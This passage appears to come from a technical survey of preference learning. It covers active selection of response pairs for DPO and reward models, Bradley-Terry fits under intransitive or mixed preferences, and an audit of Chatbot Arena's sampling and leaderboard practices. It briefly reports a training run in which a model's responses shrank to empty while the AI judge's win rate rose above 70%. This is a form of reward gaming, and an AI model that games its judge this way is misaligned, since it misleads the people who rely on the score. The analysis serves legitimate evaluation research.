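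Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, found almost the opposite. For each prompt in a standard collection, 30 open-weight models from 12 families wrote responses, and each selection rule picked two of them. An AI judge scored both for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well they followed instructions, and the response with the higher average won. The researchers then used each rule's set of pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO and, separately, a reward model.

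| Rule for choosing the pair | Gain of the language model | Gain of the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax: widest uncertainty about the winner | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling: two likely favourites | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling: likely best and worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB: largest gap in the best case | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| MaxMin: best and worst after judging all 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
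| DeltaQwen: a large and a small Qwen model, no judge | 0.137 | 0.100 |

(Scores run from 0 to 1. The language model started at 0.506, averaged over four benchmarks, and the reward model at 0.290 on one. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 for the language model and 0.02 for the reward model as noise.)

Both active wide-gap rules nearly tripled the language model's gain over random pairs. The model did better with 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs than with 60,000 random ones, hence the headline saving of five-sixths. More than half of the extra gain came from one benchmark, in which an AI judge compares responses. The reward model benefited less. It needed 40,000 selected pairs to match its performance with a full set chosen without active selection, and only DeltaUCB clearly beat both random pairs and InfoMax.

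DeltaQwen always declares the larger model's response the winner, so its labels contain no information from a judge, yet its pairs produced the best language model. DPO must therefore benefit from the texts themselves, which give it a good response to imitate and a poor one to avoid. The same pairs produced by far the worst reward model, probably because they all came from two models in one family and the reward model learned little from them about other kinds of response. DeltaQwen also did much worse when Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with two similar training methods, while their own two rules continued to do well.

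The two studies therefore measured different things. Zhao and Jun tested whether a reward model could predict the winner of every pair, including close ones, so it was useful to ask about pairs with an uncertain winner. Each of their prompts also had only two responses, so they couldn't choose a pair with a wider gap in quality. Melikidze and colleagues chose two responses out of 30 and mostly measured what a language model learned from training on them.

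Their noise levels differed too. If people judged the pairs, closely matched responses would produce many labels that contradict the reward model's final scores, and pairs with a wide gap would give cleaner training data. This effect may be weak with an AI judge that scores each response separately, so wide gaps could do even better in tests with people, or those tests could reveal problems that don't show up with the AI judge.

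### Twenty-seven comparisons with random pairs

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, asked whether active selection is worth having at all. They used online DPO, in which the language model keeps writing new responses as it trains, and compared random pairs with one active rule. That rule first picks the prompts with the highest entropy. It then picks the pairs with the widest gap in implied reward, which DPO calculates as

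implied reward = β · log(current probability of the response / original probability)

(This β is a training setting, unrelated to the raters' reliability.)

Oh and colleagues tested Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a small, weak reward model, through the stronger Skywork and Beaver to three versions of GPT-5. The tasks were harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, each with 10,000 examples. Both rules had the same labelling budget and 625 training steps, and each result is an average over three runs. The main measure was how often the judge preferred the trained model to its starting point. They also used seven standard benchmarks to check whether the model had lost general ability.

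Their results cover 27 combinations of task, judge and model. Random pairs had the higher win rate in 17:

| Task | Combinations | Random pairs ahead | Active rule ahead | Collapses with random pairs | Collapses with the active rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 12 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Helpfulness | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| General instructions | 9 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

(A collapse here means that benchmark accuracy fell by more than nine percentage points on average.)

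Many of the differences are within the variation between runs, but the pattern is clearer with the strongest judges, as random pairs were ahead in all six combinations that used a version of GPT-5. With the full GPT-5 and the 7-billion-parameter model, random pairs reached a win rate of 54.7%, while the active rule reached 49.0%, which was no better than the starting point. Oh and colleagues describe active selection as giving little or no benefit, but these results suggest that this rule may do worse than random selection.

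The active rule seemed to prevent some collapses. On the harmlessness task with random pairs, Gemma-2B lost 9.6 points of benchmark accuracy with the Beaver judge and 12.4 with DeBERTa. With active selection it lost almost nothing. The large variation suggests that one or two of the three runs went badly wrong. Oh and colleagues show a run of this model with Beaver in which responses got steadily shorter until all 16 in a sample were empty, while the judge's win rate rose above 70%, so the win rate alone would have hidden the failure. On general instructions, however, the active rule had as many collapses as random pairs, so it doesn't reliably prevent them.

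Active selection also made each cycle of writing candidate responses, selecting pairs and updating the model about 20 times slower, at 181 seconds instead of 9. The delay matters a lot when an AI judge labels the pairs almost instantly. It matters less with human judges, since one person taking 30 seconds per judgement would need 32 minutes to label 64 pairs.

Oh and colleagues list the limits of their study. No model had more than 7 billion parameters, they tried only one active rule, both datasets were general-purpose, and every label came from an AI judge.

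### Why some active rules win and others don't

The rule that Oh and colleagues tested favors pairs with a wide gap in quality, as the successful rules in *ActiveUltraFeedback* do. The outcomes probably differ partly because a single model's responses to the same prompt tend to be of similar quality, while 30 models of different sizes produce both excellent and terrible ones.

Suppose one model's responses have a standard deviation of 0.3 logits, and a program estimates their scores with an error of 0.5. Two random responses differ by about 0.3 logits on average. If the program picks the pair with the widest estimated gap among 16 responses, the true gap is only about 0.5, because most of the estimated gap is error. The same error matters little with 30 models whose scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 logits. Random pairs then differ by about 1.7 logits, and the pair with the widest estimated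 gap has a true gap of about 5.8.

The source of the scores also matters. Melikidze and colleagues trained a separate ensemble that estimated its own uncertainty. Oh and colleagues used the implied reward from the language model being trained, which has no measure of uncertainty, so their method can't distinguish a real gap from an overconfident guess.

Asghari and colleagues got good results from a single model's responses by choosing pairs by disagreement instead of wide gaps. Their 9-billion-parameter language model needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match one trained conventionally on 200,000. Active selection explains only part of this tenfold saving, because the new method also updated both the language model and the reward model after every 64 labels, while in the conventional version every response came from the original model. The fair comparison for pair selection is another of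 their versions, which also updated continuously but drew two of the 16 responses at random. That version also improved greatly on conventional training, though active selection did better still. They projected a thousandfold saving at a million labels by extending fitted curves far beyond the data.

Their rater was also simulated. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, another Google model, scored both responses, and a random draw with Bradley-Terry probabilities decided the winner. Real raters disagree in ways that no single score can describe. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) includes a rare test with human labels, though on simulated control tasks instead of text. With crowdsourced answers, no active method beat the same method with randomly chosen pairs. None predicted the answers well either, so the labels may have been too inconsistent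 for any selection rule to help.

The case for active querying is therefore strongest when the responses vary widely and a separate reward model can estimate its own uncertainty. Before committing its budget, a project can check both conditions by labeling a few hundred random pairs, measuring how well the ensemble predicts the raters' choices, and counting how often its active rule would choose a pair that raters find meaningfully different. The fairest baseline is random pairs from the same responses, since a more varied pool can improve the results even when pairs are chosen at random.

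### Whose responses enter the pool

Every rule so far selects from responses that a model has already written. If a model writes a certain kind of response 1% of the time, 16 samples have a 15% chance of including one. At 0.1%, the chance is 1.6%. Asghari and colleagues sample each next word or word fragment only from the model's five most likely options, so a response that needs a less likely one at any point can never appear.

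In these studies, a rater who thinks both responses miss the point must still pick one, whereas a wiki survey participant who dislikes both ideas can add a better one. People have more influence earlier, when they write the example answers that the language model learns to imitate. The developer decides who writes those examples, which models supply the responses to compare, and which prompts the models answer.

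Using 30 models gives a broader pool of responses than using one, but the models may still share habits and gaps. Melikidze and colleagues also gave each model a randomly chosen principle to follow (helpfulness, truthfulness or honesty), which adds variety along lines the researchers picked. All 30 models may still fail to produce, for example, a response that reflects a minority culture's way of giving advice.

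Selection rules can narrow the pool further. The filter in *AERO* drops any pair for which the ensemble predicts a split among raters closer than about 71 to 29. Many of those pairs will be trivial, but some will divide raters because they hold different values. For example, raters would never see a pair of answers to a moral question if the ensemble predicted that 60% would prefer one and 40% the other. Choosing raters by their estimated reliability has a similar effect if it removes people who would have disagreed.

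A developer could widen the pool by letting raters write or edit a response when both are poor, then giving it to other raters to compare. The new response would need a guaranteed number of comparisons, like an idea added late to a wiki survey. Otherwise, an active rule may not select it, because a reward model trained only on model-written text may score it badly.

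## Checking whether the ranking depends on which pairs were asked

Most of the distortions described so far, such as the stretching of adaptive scales, shrink as answers accumulate. But when the preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, the fitted scores depend on how often raters compared each pair, however large the budget.

If the model is true, the choice of pairs affects only precision in the long run. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) that fitting the model then recovers the true win probability of every pair in the data. If the comparison graph is connected, those probabilities determine the score gap between any two items, so all connected schedules lead to the same scores.

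They also worked out what the fit does when the model is false. It picks the scores that minimise

Σ (pair's share of the comparisons) × D(true win rate ‖ fitted win rate)

summed over all pairs. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence again, here measuring how badly the scores misstate a pair's win rate. The scores are therefore a compromise in which a pair with 100 comparisons counts 100 times as much as a pair with one, and a pair that nobody compared doesn't count at all.

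### Three options in a cycle

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. The winner depends on how often raters compare C with A:

| Comparisons of C with A, relative to each other pair | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0 | −0.41 | A |
| Half as many | 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | A |
| Equally many | 0 | 0 | 0 | three-way tie |
| Twice as many | −0.08 | 0 | 0.08 | C |

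Leaving out A against B instead makes B the winner, and leaving out B against C makes C the winner.

When a pair is missing, the model fills it in from the other two. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) gives the formula:

P(A beats C) = P(A beats B) · P(B beats C) / [1 + 2 · P(A beats B) · P(B beats C) − P(A beats B) − P(B beats C)]

With two win rates of 60%, the predicted chance that A beats C is 0.36/0.52, or 69%, but the true figure is 40%. After 1,000 answers on each of the two pairs, an analyst would report that A leads C by 0.81 logits, with a standard error of 0.09. More answers on these pairs would shrink the standard error without correcting the estimate.

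Those 2,000 answers would not reveal the mistake because, as with the star and chain schedules earlier, no pairs are left over for testing the model. Singh and Davidov (2026) proved in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that the same is true whenever the compared pairs form a tree, a connected graph with no loops.

The ranking can depend on the pairs even when there is no cycle. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and A beats C only 55% of the time. The majority result for each pair fits the order A, B, C, but from the first two rates the model predicts that A beats C 84% of the time. Fitting the model without the comparisons of A with B ranks B first, and fitting it without the comparisons of B with C ranks C ahead of B.

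### Consistent people, inconsistent groups

A cycle can arise even when every rater has a consistent ranking. Suppose a third of the raters rank the options A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Each rater picks the option they rank higher 80% of the time. Two of the three groups put A above B, so A beats B with probability ⅔ × 0.8 + ⅓ × 0.2, or 60%. The same calculation applies to B against C and to C against A, which gives the cycle in the table. In *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, Makhijani and Ugander (2018) model each comparison as a vote among several consistent orderings.

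Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects raters' answers but is missing from the model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions they had. One well-known training dataset combines answers from raters who judged helpfulness with answers from raters who judged harmlessness, but an ordinary reward model's input doesn't include which criterion was used. Their method estimates a range of scores for each response instead of a single score, and it detected the conflict between the two criteria without labels for which one each rater used. A wide range is a sign that raters disagree, but someone still has to decide whose preference should prevail.

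Two groups of raters are enough to make the ranking depend on which pairs were asked. Suppose 95% of raters put response C 5 logits above B, and A 1 logit above B. The other 5% put B 5 logits above both A and C. Across all raters, A beats B 69% of the time. But B beats C 5.6% of the time and A beats C only 4.2% of the time, because the smaller group almost always picks B over C but picks A over C only half the time.

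Most people prefer A to B, but if almost every comparison involves C, the fit puts B 0.30 logits above A. The fit ranks B above A whenever the two are compared with each other less than about once for every 28 times that each is compared with C. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) analyse such cases in *Distortion of AI Alignment* and describe the fit as sacrificing accuracy on the rarely observed pair.

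The order of A and B can matter even when C is far ahead of both. If the language model almost never produces C before training, the penalty for drifting from its starting point means that training mostly moves it between A and B. Here it would move towards B. Gölz and colleagues proved that the resulting loss in average satisfaction can grow exponentially with the strength of the preferences. Their proof relies on raters comparing a mix of responses very different from the mix the model writes. They leave open how large the loss can be when the two mixes match.

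### Near-copies of an option

Adding copies of C has the same effect as comparing C more often. In the 60% cycle, suppose the pool gains a fourth option that is almost identical to C, and raters compare all six pairs equally often. B now usually beats two of its opponents, and A usually loses to two. The three-way tie breaks, and B ranks first, 0.1 logits ahead of both copies of C and 0.2 ahead of A, even though no rater's preferences have changed. If the Bradley-Terry model were true, the copy would make no difference in the long run.

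In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved that the standard way of fitting reward models has this weakness. They also tested the method on descriptions of Paris, using a language model to write the descriptions and to play three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The reward model trained on the original data gave romance the highest scores. When they added near-copies of some descriptions, art scored highest.

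Their remedy gives each option a weight equal to the share of the space of possible options that lies closer to it than to any other option in the pool. They multiply each pair's term in the likelihood by both options' weights. In a two-dimensional example, an option has a weight of 0.375. Adding a near-copy gives the two options weights of 0.025 and 0.395, a total only slightly above the original weight. In the 60% cycle, halving the weights of the two copies of C restores the tie. In the Paris test, adding the copies barely changed the weighted scores.

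The method needs a measure of distance between responses, which for text usually means comparing lists of numbers that a language model produces. A poor measure could treat two opposite responses as copies because they share most of their words. An odd response far from all the others would get a large weight even if nobody wanted it. The proof assumes many judgments on every pair, but in real training data a response often appears in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses first, and they don't claim to know how common harmful copies are in practice.

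Any reward model trained on samples from one language model has a version of this problem, because the language model's most common styles act like large sets of copies. The scores describe how a response fares against that mix. If training changes what the model writes, or a developer draws responses from 30 models instead of one, the same raters' comparisons could produce a different ranking. Active querying also affects the ranking, since a rule that favours uncertain pairs gives those pairs more influence over the fitted scores.

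### Reweighting the answers

Inverse probability weighting aims to give every pair the same influence. Let π be the probability with which the pairing rule chose a pair, y the result, and p the fitted chance that the first option wins. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, use a weighted likelihood, which amounts to choosing the scores that maximise

Σ (1/π) · [y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)]

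summed over all comparisons. A pair that the rule chooses 10% of the time contributes to a tenth of the comparisons, but each contribution counts ten times. On average, π × (1/π) is 1 for every pair, so the uneven selection cancels out.

Reweighting fails if some pair has π = 0, because that pair produces no answers to reweight. If raters never compare C with A, the reweighted fit still ranks A first in the cycle.

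The software also has to record π for each comparison when it chooses the pair. That is easy for random draws and for a wiki survey's catch-up rule, which calculate the probabilities anyway. Always choosing the most informative pair gives that pair a probability of 1 and every other pair 0. If the schedule didn't depend on the answers and covered every pair, an analyst can divide by each pair's number of comparisons instead of π. This is unreliable under adaptive pairing, because the number of comparisons may depend on chance in the early answers.

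Mixing in random pairs keeps every π above zero, but some can still be tiny. If 20% of comparisons are random and the pool has 300 essays, a pair that the adaptive rule ignores has about a 1 in 224,000 chance of being chosen for each comparison. Most such pairs will never come up in a study of 3,000 comparisons, and the few that do will have very large weights.

Even moderate weights reduce precision. Suppose raters compare C with A one-tenth as often as they compare each of the other pairs. After reweighting, 1,000 answers give only about as much precision as 360 answers spread evenly across the pairs. Capping the largest weights makes the scores steadier but brings back some of the original imbalance.

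Weighting all pairs equally isn't neutral either, so someone has to decide which opponents each option should face. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that with equal weights, the fitted order is the order of average win rates, and adding near-copies of an option changes those averages. This is also how parks overtook bike lanes in the wiki survey example once gardens joined the pool.

### Standard errors that allow for a wrong model

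The usual standard errors assume that the model is true and that each answer counts once. Robust standard errors drop both assumptions. They use the information matrix L from the section on fixed designs, with each answer's information multiplied by its weight, and a second matrix V, built from the squared surprises (y − p)² and the squared weights:

variance of the scores ≈ L† V L†

Statisticians call this a sandwich estimate because V sits between two copies of L†. If the model is true and all the weights are 1, V is close to L and the formula reduces to the usual one. Chiang and colleagues chose the sandwich estimate over a bootstrap because it gave narrower intervals in large samples.

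A robust standard error measures how much the compromise would vary if the project collected new answers in the same way, not how far it would move under a different choice of pairs. For the cycle with a missing pair, the robust standard error of the gap between A and C is still 0.09 logits. If some raters answer many questions, the analyst should also add up each rater's surprises before squaring, because one person's answers tend to be correlated.

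### The table behind the scores

A table of pairwise win rates, with the number of answers in each cell, shows what the scores leave out. Cattelan prints one for 303 students in Vienna who compared six universities as places to spend a semester abroad. St. Gallen beat Barcelona by 144 votes to 134, with 25 students undecided, yet the fitted scale puts Barcelona slightly higher because it did better against some of the other universities. The table also shows that 91 students overlooked the comparison between Paris and Milan. If each undecided student counts as half a vote for each side, the scores reproduce all 15 win rates to within about 3 percentage points, so a single scale works well here.

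When the pool of options is large, as in New York's wiki survey, much of the table is blank. An analyst can still group the options, perhaps by topic or by who proposed them, and report the win rates between groups.

A formal test compares the whole table with the fitted scores. For the Bradley-Terry model, Singh and Davidov propose

Σ (number of comparisons) × (observed win rate − fitted win rate)²

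summed over the pairs with answers. The analyst simulates many sets of answers from the fitted scores, using the same pairs, and checks whether the real total is unusually large. Singh and Davidov report only preliminary experiments with this version. Their main results are for data that record the margin of victory. In simulations with 30 options, two overlapping cycles and ten comparisons per pair, their test detected the problem 82% of the time. The traditional method, which counts cycles of three, managed 8%.

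Cycles are harder to detect when some pairs are compared much more often than others. In another simulation, a few pairs had 10 or 20 comparisons each and the rest averaged 2.5. The test detected a weaker cycle among the well-covered pairs 11% of the time when it included every pair, but 68% of the time when it included only pairs with at least ten comparisons.

In a test of nine seasons of American professional basketball, a single scale didn't fit any season. But a team involved in a cycle one season had only a 51% chance of being in one the next season, compared with 39% for other teams. A test can therefore show convincingly that a scale doesn't fit without identifying which options are responsible.

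Passing the test doesn't prove that the scores measure quality. Pukdee and colleagues showed that the Bradley-Terry formula holds exactly whenever one source writes all the winning responses and another independently writes all the losing ones. A response's score is then the logarithm of the first source's probability of writing it divided by the second source's. The DeltaQwen pairs from the previous section, in which the larger model always won, could therefore fit the formula perfectly even if a reward model trained on them learned only to recognise the larger model's responses.

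### Separating the consistent part from the cyclic part

The win rates can also show how much of the pattern a single scale could ever explain. The analyst converts each win rate to logits and splits it in two:

log-odds that i beats j = (sᵢ − sⱼ) + cyclic part

If every pair has answers, sᵢ is the sum of option i's log-odds against all the others, divided by the number of options. In the example with win rates of 70%, 70% and 55%, the log-odds are 0.85, 0.85 and 0.20:

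| Pair | Log-odds | Consistent part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| B against C | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| A against C | 0.20 | 0.70 | −0.50 |

Leaving out a pair could change the order because the cyclic part accounts for half of the total sum of squares, even though the majorities form no cycle.

The method comes from *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008), which also covers tables with missing comparisons. These tables can have an additional "harmonic" part, which measures inconsistency around loops of four or more options that can't be broken down into triangles of compared options. The efficient schedule that compared options only across two groups of four contains no triangles, so any inconsistency in its results is harmonic.

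Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, warn that an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit doesn't recover the consistent part exactly, even when raters compare all pairs equally often. In the example, the fit gives a gap of 0.34 between A and B instead of 0.35, but the error can be larger when win rates are extreme. Their own model estimates both parts together and pulls the cyclic part towards zero unless the answers support it.

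With 300 options, the cyclic part has 44,551 free values, so a study with 3,000 answers can't estimate it without strong assumptions. A simpler alternative gives each option several scores instead of one, but Makhijani and Ugander proved that any such model that can produce cycles has a likelihood that isn't concave. Bradley-Terry fits are dependable because their likelihood is concave. Without that property, the software may stop at scores that aren't the best fit.

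### Refitting under several weightings

The most practical check is to fit the scores several times with different weights and see which ranks change. A sensible set would include:

- the answers as collected
- equal weight for every pair that has answers
- one shared weight for each group of near-copies
- the pool without each option, or each type of option, in turn
- for a reward model, weights that match the responses the language model writes now

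The university data show what the results can look like. With equal weights, average win rates give the order directly, so this version needs no software:

| University left out | Barcelona's average win rate | St. Gallen's average win rate | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 46.4% | Barcelona |
| London | 52.1% | 51.1% | Barcelona |
| Paris | 47.9% | 47.4% | Barcelona |
| Milan | 44.8% | 45.3% | St. Gallen |
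| Stockholm | 42.6% | 43.2% | St. Gallen |

London always comes first, Paris second and Stockholm last, and Milan stays below both Barcelona and St. Gallen. Only the order of Barcelona and St. Gallen depends on which pairs were asked. The gap between their fitted scores is also much smaller than its standard error, so it is more accurate to report them as tied for third place.

If a rank changes by more than the standard errors can explain, the problem is more serious, because a larger study would have it too. The analyst should then report the range of ranks and look for groups of raters who disagree.

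Reweighting can't test a pair that has no answers, so part of the budget is worth reserving for pairs that close a loop in the comparison graph. In the 60% cycle, the model predicted that A would beat C 69% of the time. About 28 direct comparisons of A and C would have had a 90% chance of exposing the error.

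## Checking whose options were compared: public AI leaderboards

Refitting the scores can show which ranks depend on the mix of answers, but only for options that raters saw. Someone also has to check who entered the pool, how often each option came up and whether anyone held results back. Public AI leaderboards are a good case to study because outside researchers have audited the best-known one and its organisers have replied in detail.

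### How Chatbot Arena picks its pairs

Researchers, mostly at UC Berkeley, opened Chatbot Arena in April 2023. It later became a company called LMArena, now Arena. A visitor types any prompt and two anonymous AI models answer it. The visitor can keep chatting before choosing a winner, a tie or "both are bad", and learns the models' names only after voting. A Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores on Elo's scale, where 1 logit is about 174 points. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes.

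Visitors choose the prompt, but the software chooses the models. Chiang and colleagues proposed drawing each pair with

chance ∝ √(V/n) − √(V/(n + 1))

where n is the number of votes the pair has had and V is the estimated variance of its result. The rule therefore favours pairs whose confidence interval would shrink most with one more vote.

If V is the variance of a single vote, p(1−p), a pair's chance of being chosen is roughly proportional to 1/n^1.5, where n is the number of votes it already has. A pair with 1,000 votes is then about 31 times less likely to be chosen than an equally close pair with 100. The closeness of the match has much less effect. A pair in which one model wins 90% of the time has 60% of the chance of an even pair with the same number of votes. In practice, this is close to the wiki survey's catch-up rule with α = 1.5.

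It gives new models many more comparisons. Suppose 49 models have 200 votes on every pair, and a new, equally good model has ten votes on its pair with each of them. The new model would appear in about 78% of the next draws, compared with 4% under uniform sampling.

Chiang and colleagues fitted scores to 213,576 real votes, then tested the rule on votes simulated from those scores. Estimating the pairs' win rates to a set precision took 4,400 votes with the rule and 6,800 with random pairs. Estimating the models' scores took 16,400 votes instead of 17,200, a saving of only 5%. A score draws on all of a model's comparisons, so it matters less which pair gets the next vote. The possible saving is also smaller when the models are close in strength. If their scores have a standard deviation of 100 points, random pairs already provide about 0.22 units of information per vote, and perfect matching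 would save only about 12% of the votes.

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) compared three ways of allocating 12 extra votes to narrow one model's confidence interval. The paper's own method estimates how much each possible vote would reduce that model's uncertainty. On average, it narrowed the interval by 0.37%, compared with 0.32% for a version of Arena's rule and 0.02% for random pairs.

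The gap between the two targeted methods is small, and Arena's rule did better on one of the datasets. Random pairs did badly largely because they rarely included the right model. In a pool of 64, 12 random pairs have only about a 32% chance of including a given model.

### An audit by a competitor

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that Arena was using the 2024 rule. The study combined data on 2 million battles between January 2024 and April 2025, covering 243 public models from 42 developers.

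Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company with its own models on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to come up less often than its rivals. The organisers have commercial interests too, because LMArena began selling evaluation services to AI labs in September 2025.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed several of the audit's findings in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. The disagreement is easier to judge if we separate four effects that the audit describes together: less precise scores, unequal access to data, selection among private variants and the retirement of models.

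### Fewer comparisons make a score less precise

Singh and colleagues measured the share of a day's battles in which each model appeared. The most-shown models from OpenAI and Google reached 34% on their busiest days, compared with 22% for xAI, 18% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka, a smaller company. About 38 models were still in regular use by April 2025, so if all had been shown equally, each would have appeared in about 5% of battles.

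The peaks probably overstate the usual rates. Singh and colleagues calculated them from about 5,800 battles collected over three months, or about 65 a day if collection was even. At that sample size, a model with a true rate of 20% would exceed 30% on at least one day by chance. But chance can't explain a tenfold gap between developers, and LMArena confirmed that it showed the best models more often to improve visitors' experience.

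A low rate makes a model's score less certain but doesn't by itself lower it. Against evenly matched, well-measured opponents, the score's 95% confidence interval is about ±22 points with 1,000 votes and ±7 with 10,000.

Under Arena's old ranking method, this uncertainty could improve a model's rank, which was one plus the number of models whose intervals lay entirely above its own. Suppose a model scores 1,300 and three rivals, each with an interval of ±7, score 1,310, 1,320 and 1,325. The model ranks third if its own interval is also ±7, but joint first if it is ±22. In November 2025, Arena began ordering models by score and showing the range of ranks each could plausibly have.

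### More battles also mean more data

Developers who run their own models on Arena see the prompts visitors send to those models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while the 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Private testing increases a developer's share. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

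LMArena replied that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard's battles, not 8.8% as the audit implied. The figures differ mostly because the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings the audit's total to 38.6%.

To find out whether the data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training mix. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena, these versions beat a similar-sized Llama model 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time, respectively. Their scores on a general knowledge test did not improve.

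LMArena fairly objected that an AI judge, not Arena's visitors, decided those wins. The experiment also compares having some Arena data with having none, so it can't show how much an extra ten percentage points of the total would help a large lab. But recent prompts clearly have some value, because about 7% of the prompts from December 2024 came up again, word for word, in January.

### Choosing the best of 27 variants

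Developers could test unreleased models on Arena under anonymous names. Singh and colleagues tried to identify who had made these models by asking the models themselves, which is an imperfect method. They counted 27 from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. According to the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the developer with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

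Testing many variants raises the best score for two reasons. The variants really differ, with some standard deviation τ, and each measured score also has a standard error s. Among N variants, the best measured score exceeds their average by about

c · √(τ² + s²)

where c is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal curve, about 2.0 for 27 variants. A share s²/(τ² + s²) of the gain is luck, and the rest is real improvement.

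| Votes per variant | Real spread among the 27 variants (τ) | Gain of the best measured score | Part due to luck | Part due to a better variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | none | 22 points | 22 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 15 points | 37 points | 13 | 24 |
| 3,000 | none | 13 points | 13 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 15 points | 33 points | 5 | 28 |

Singh and colleagues simulated the same effect. In one passage they report a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, and in another a gain of about 100 points from ten. LMArena correctly objected that the gain depends on the spread the simulation assumes, as the formula shows. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

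That estimate covers only the part of the gain due to luck. If the pre-release votes stay in the average, another 3,000 votes after release would halve that part. The part due to finding a better variant would remain, and a developer who tests only one model can't get it.

Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. LMArena replied that the difference is ordinary noise because the confidence intervals overlap. But noise raises the expected score of a developer who can keep the higher result and discard the lower one. With two identical copies measured this precisely, the gain is about 6 points on average.

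LMArena considers it useful for developers to identify their best model, and it is, provided Arena's visitors prefer the same variant that other users would want. Meta's entry shows the risk that these preferences differ. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the organisers as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that its model on the leaderboard had been customised to please human voters. The organisers then added the version that people could download.

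Willison was disappointed that the organisers' first replies did not address selective publication. The public could also have used the 26 or so unpublished scores to help judge how reliably Meta could build a good model.

### What happens when models retire

Arena's code listed 47 models as retired. Singh and colleagues found 205 that hardly ever appeared any more, mostly without any notice.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" argues that retiring models can break up the comparison graph. In one simulation of 2,000 battles among seven models, four ended up in the wrong place in the ranking when only some pairs could meet. But the simulation doesn't show that Arena's graph had broken. Arena keeps counting a retired model's old battles, so retirement can't remove an existing link. A complete break would require a group of new models that never met any of the older ones.

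A more likely problem is that old and new models answered different questions. The share of Arena's prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% by January 2025. A model that was good at Russian but was retired early would not have benefited from this change.

Singh and colleagues simulated this with four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on one task but only 20% on the other. Halfway through, the mix of prompts shifted towards the second task. Retiring D at that point produced a different final ranking of all four models than keeping it. More votes on the remaining models would not fix this, because D's performance on the new prompts would still be unknown.

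### The policy in 2026

Arena has changed its sampling policy more than once since the audit. Under the September 2025 version (LMArena, 2025), a public model's chance of selection rose with its score and uncertainty. By April 2026, Arena (2026) had moved to "typically uniform" sampling, with more battles for new and leading models where that improved the experience. Arena's latest version keeps uniform sampling as the norm and allows adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience", but no longer gives new and leading models as examples.

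| Complaint | Arena's practice in 2026 | Does it answer the complaint? |
|---|---|---|
| Some public models appear far more often | Usually equal chances, with adjustments at Arena's discretion | Largely, but Arena sets no limit on the adjustments |
| A lucky private score carries over to launch | Arena labels the score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive | Mostly |
| Developers hide the scores of rejected variants | Developers can test several variants and withdraw any of them, and Arena reports the results to them privately | No |
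| The tested model differs from the released one | For early releases, the developer confirms in writing that they are identical, and Arena removes the model if they are not | Yes, for early releases |
| Models disappear without notice | Arena keeps a public list of retired models | Yes, though open models have no protected share |
| Developers receive unequal amounts of data | Developers of unreleased models still receive conversations from the tests | No |

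Uniform sampling applies only to public models. Arena requires at least 20% of battles to be between two public models, and the rest to include at least one. Unreleased models could therefore appear in up to 80% of battles, or 40% of all appearances. Arena may not reach that limit, but the rule allows a lot of testing of models whose scores may never become public.

Since July 2025, Arena has also given less weight to each battle from an overrepresented group, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. This widened the confidence intervals and produced more ties. Inverse weighting can't supply data for pairs of models that are never compared, or for a retired model on new kinds of prompt, so Arena's policy goes too far in saying that it keeps the scores unbiased whatever the sampling probabilities.

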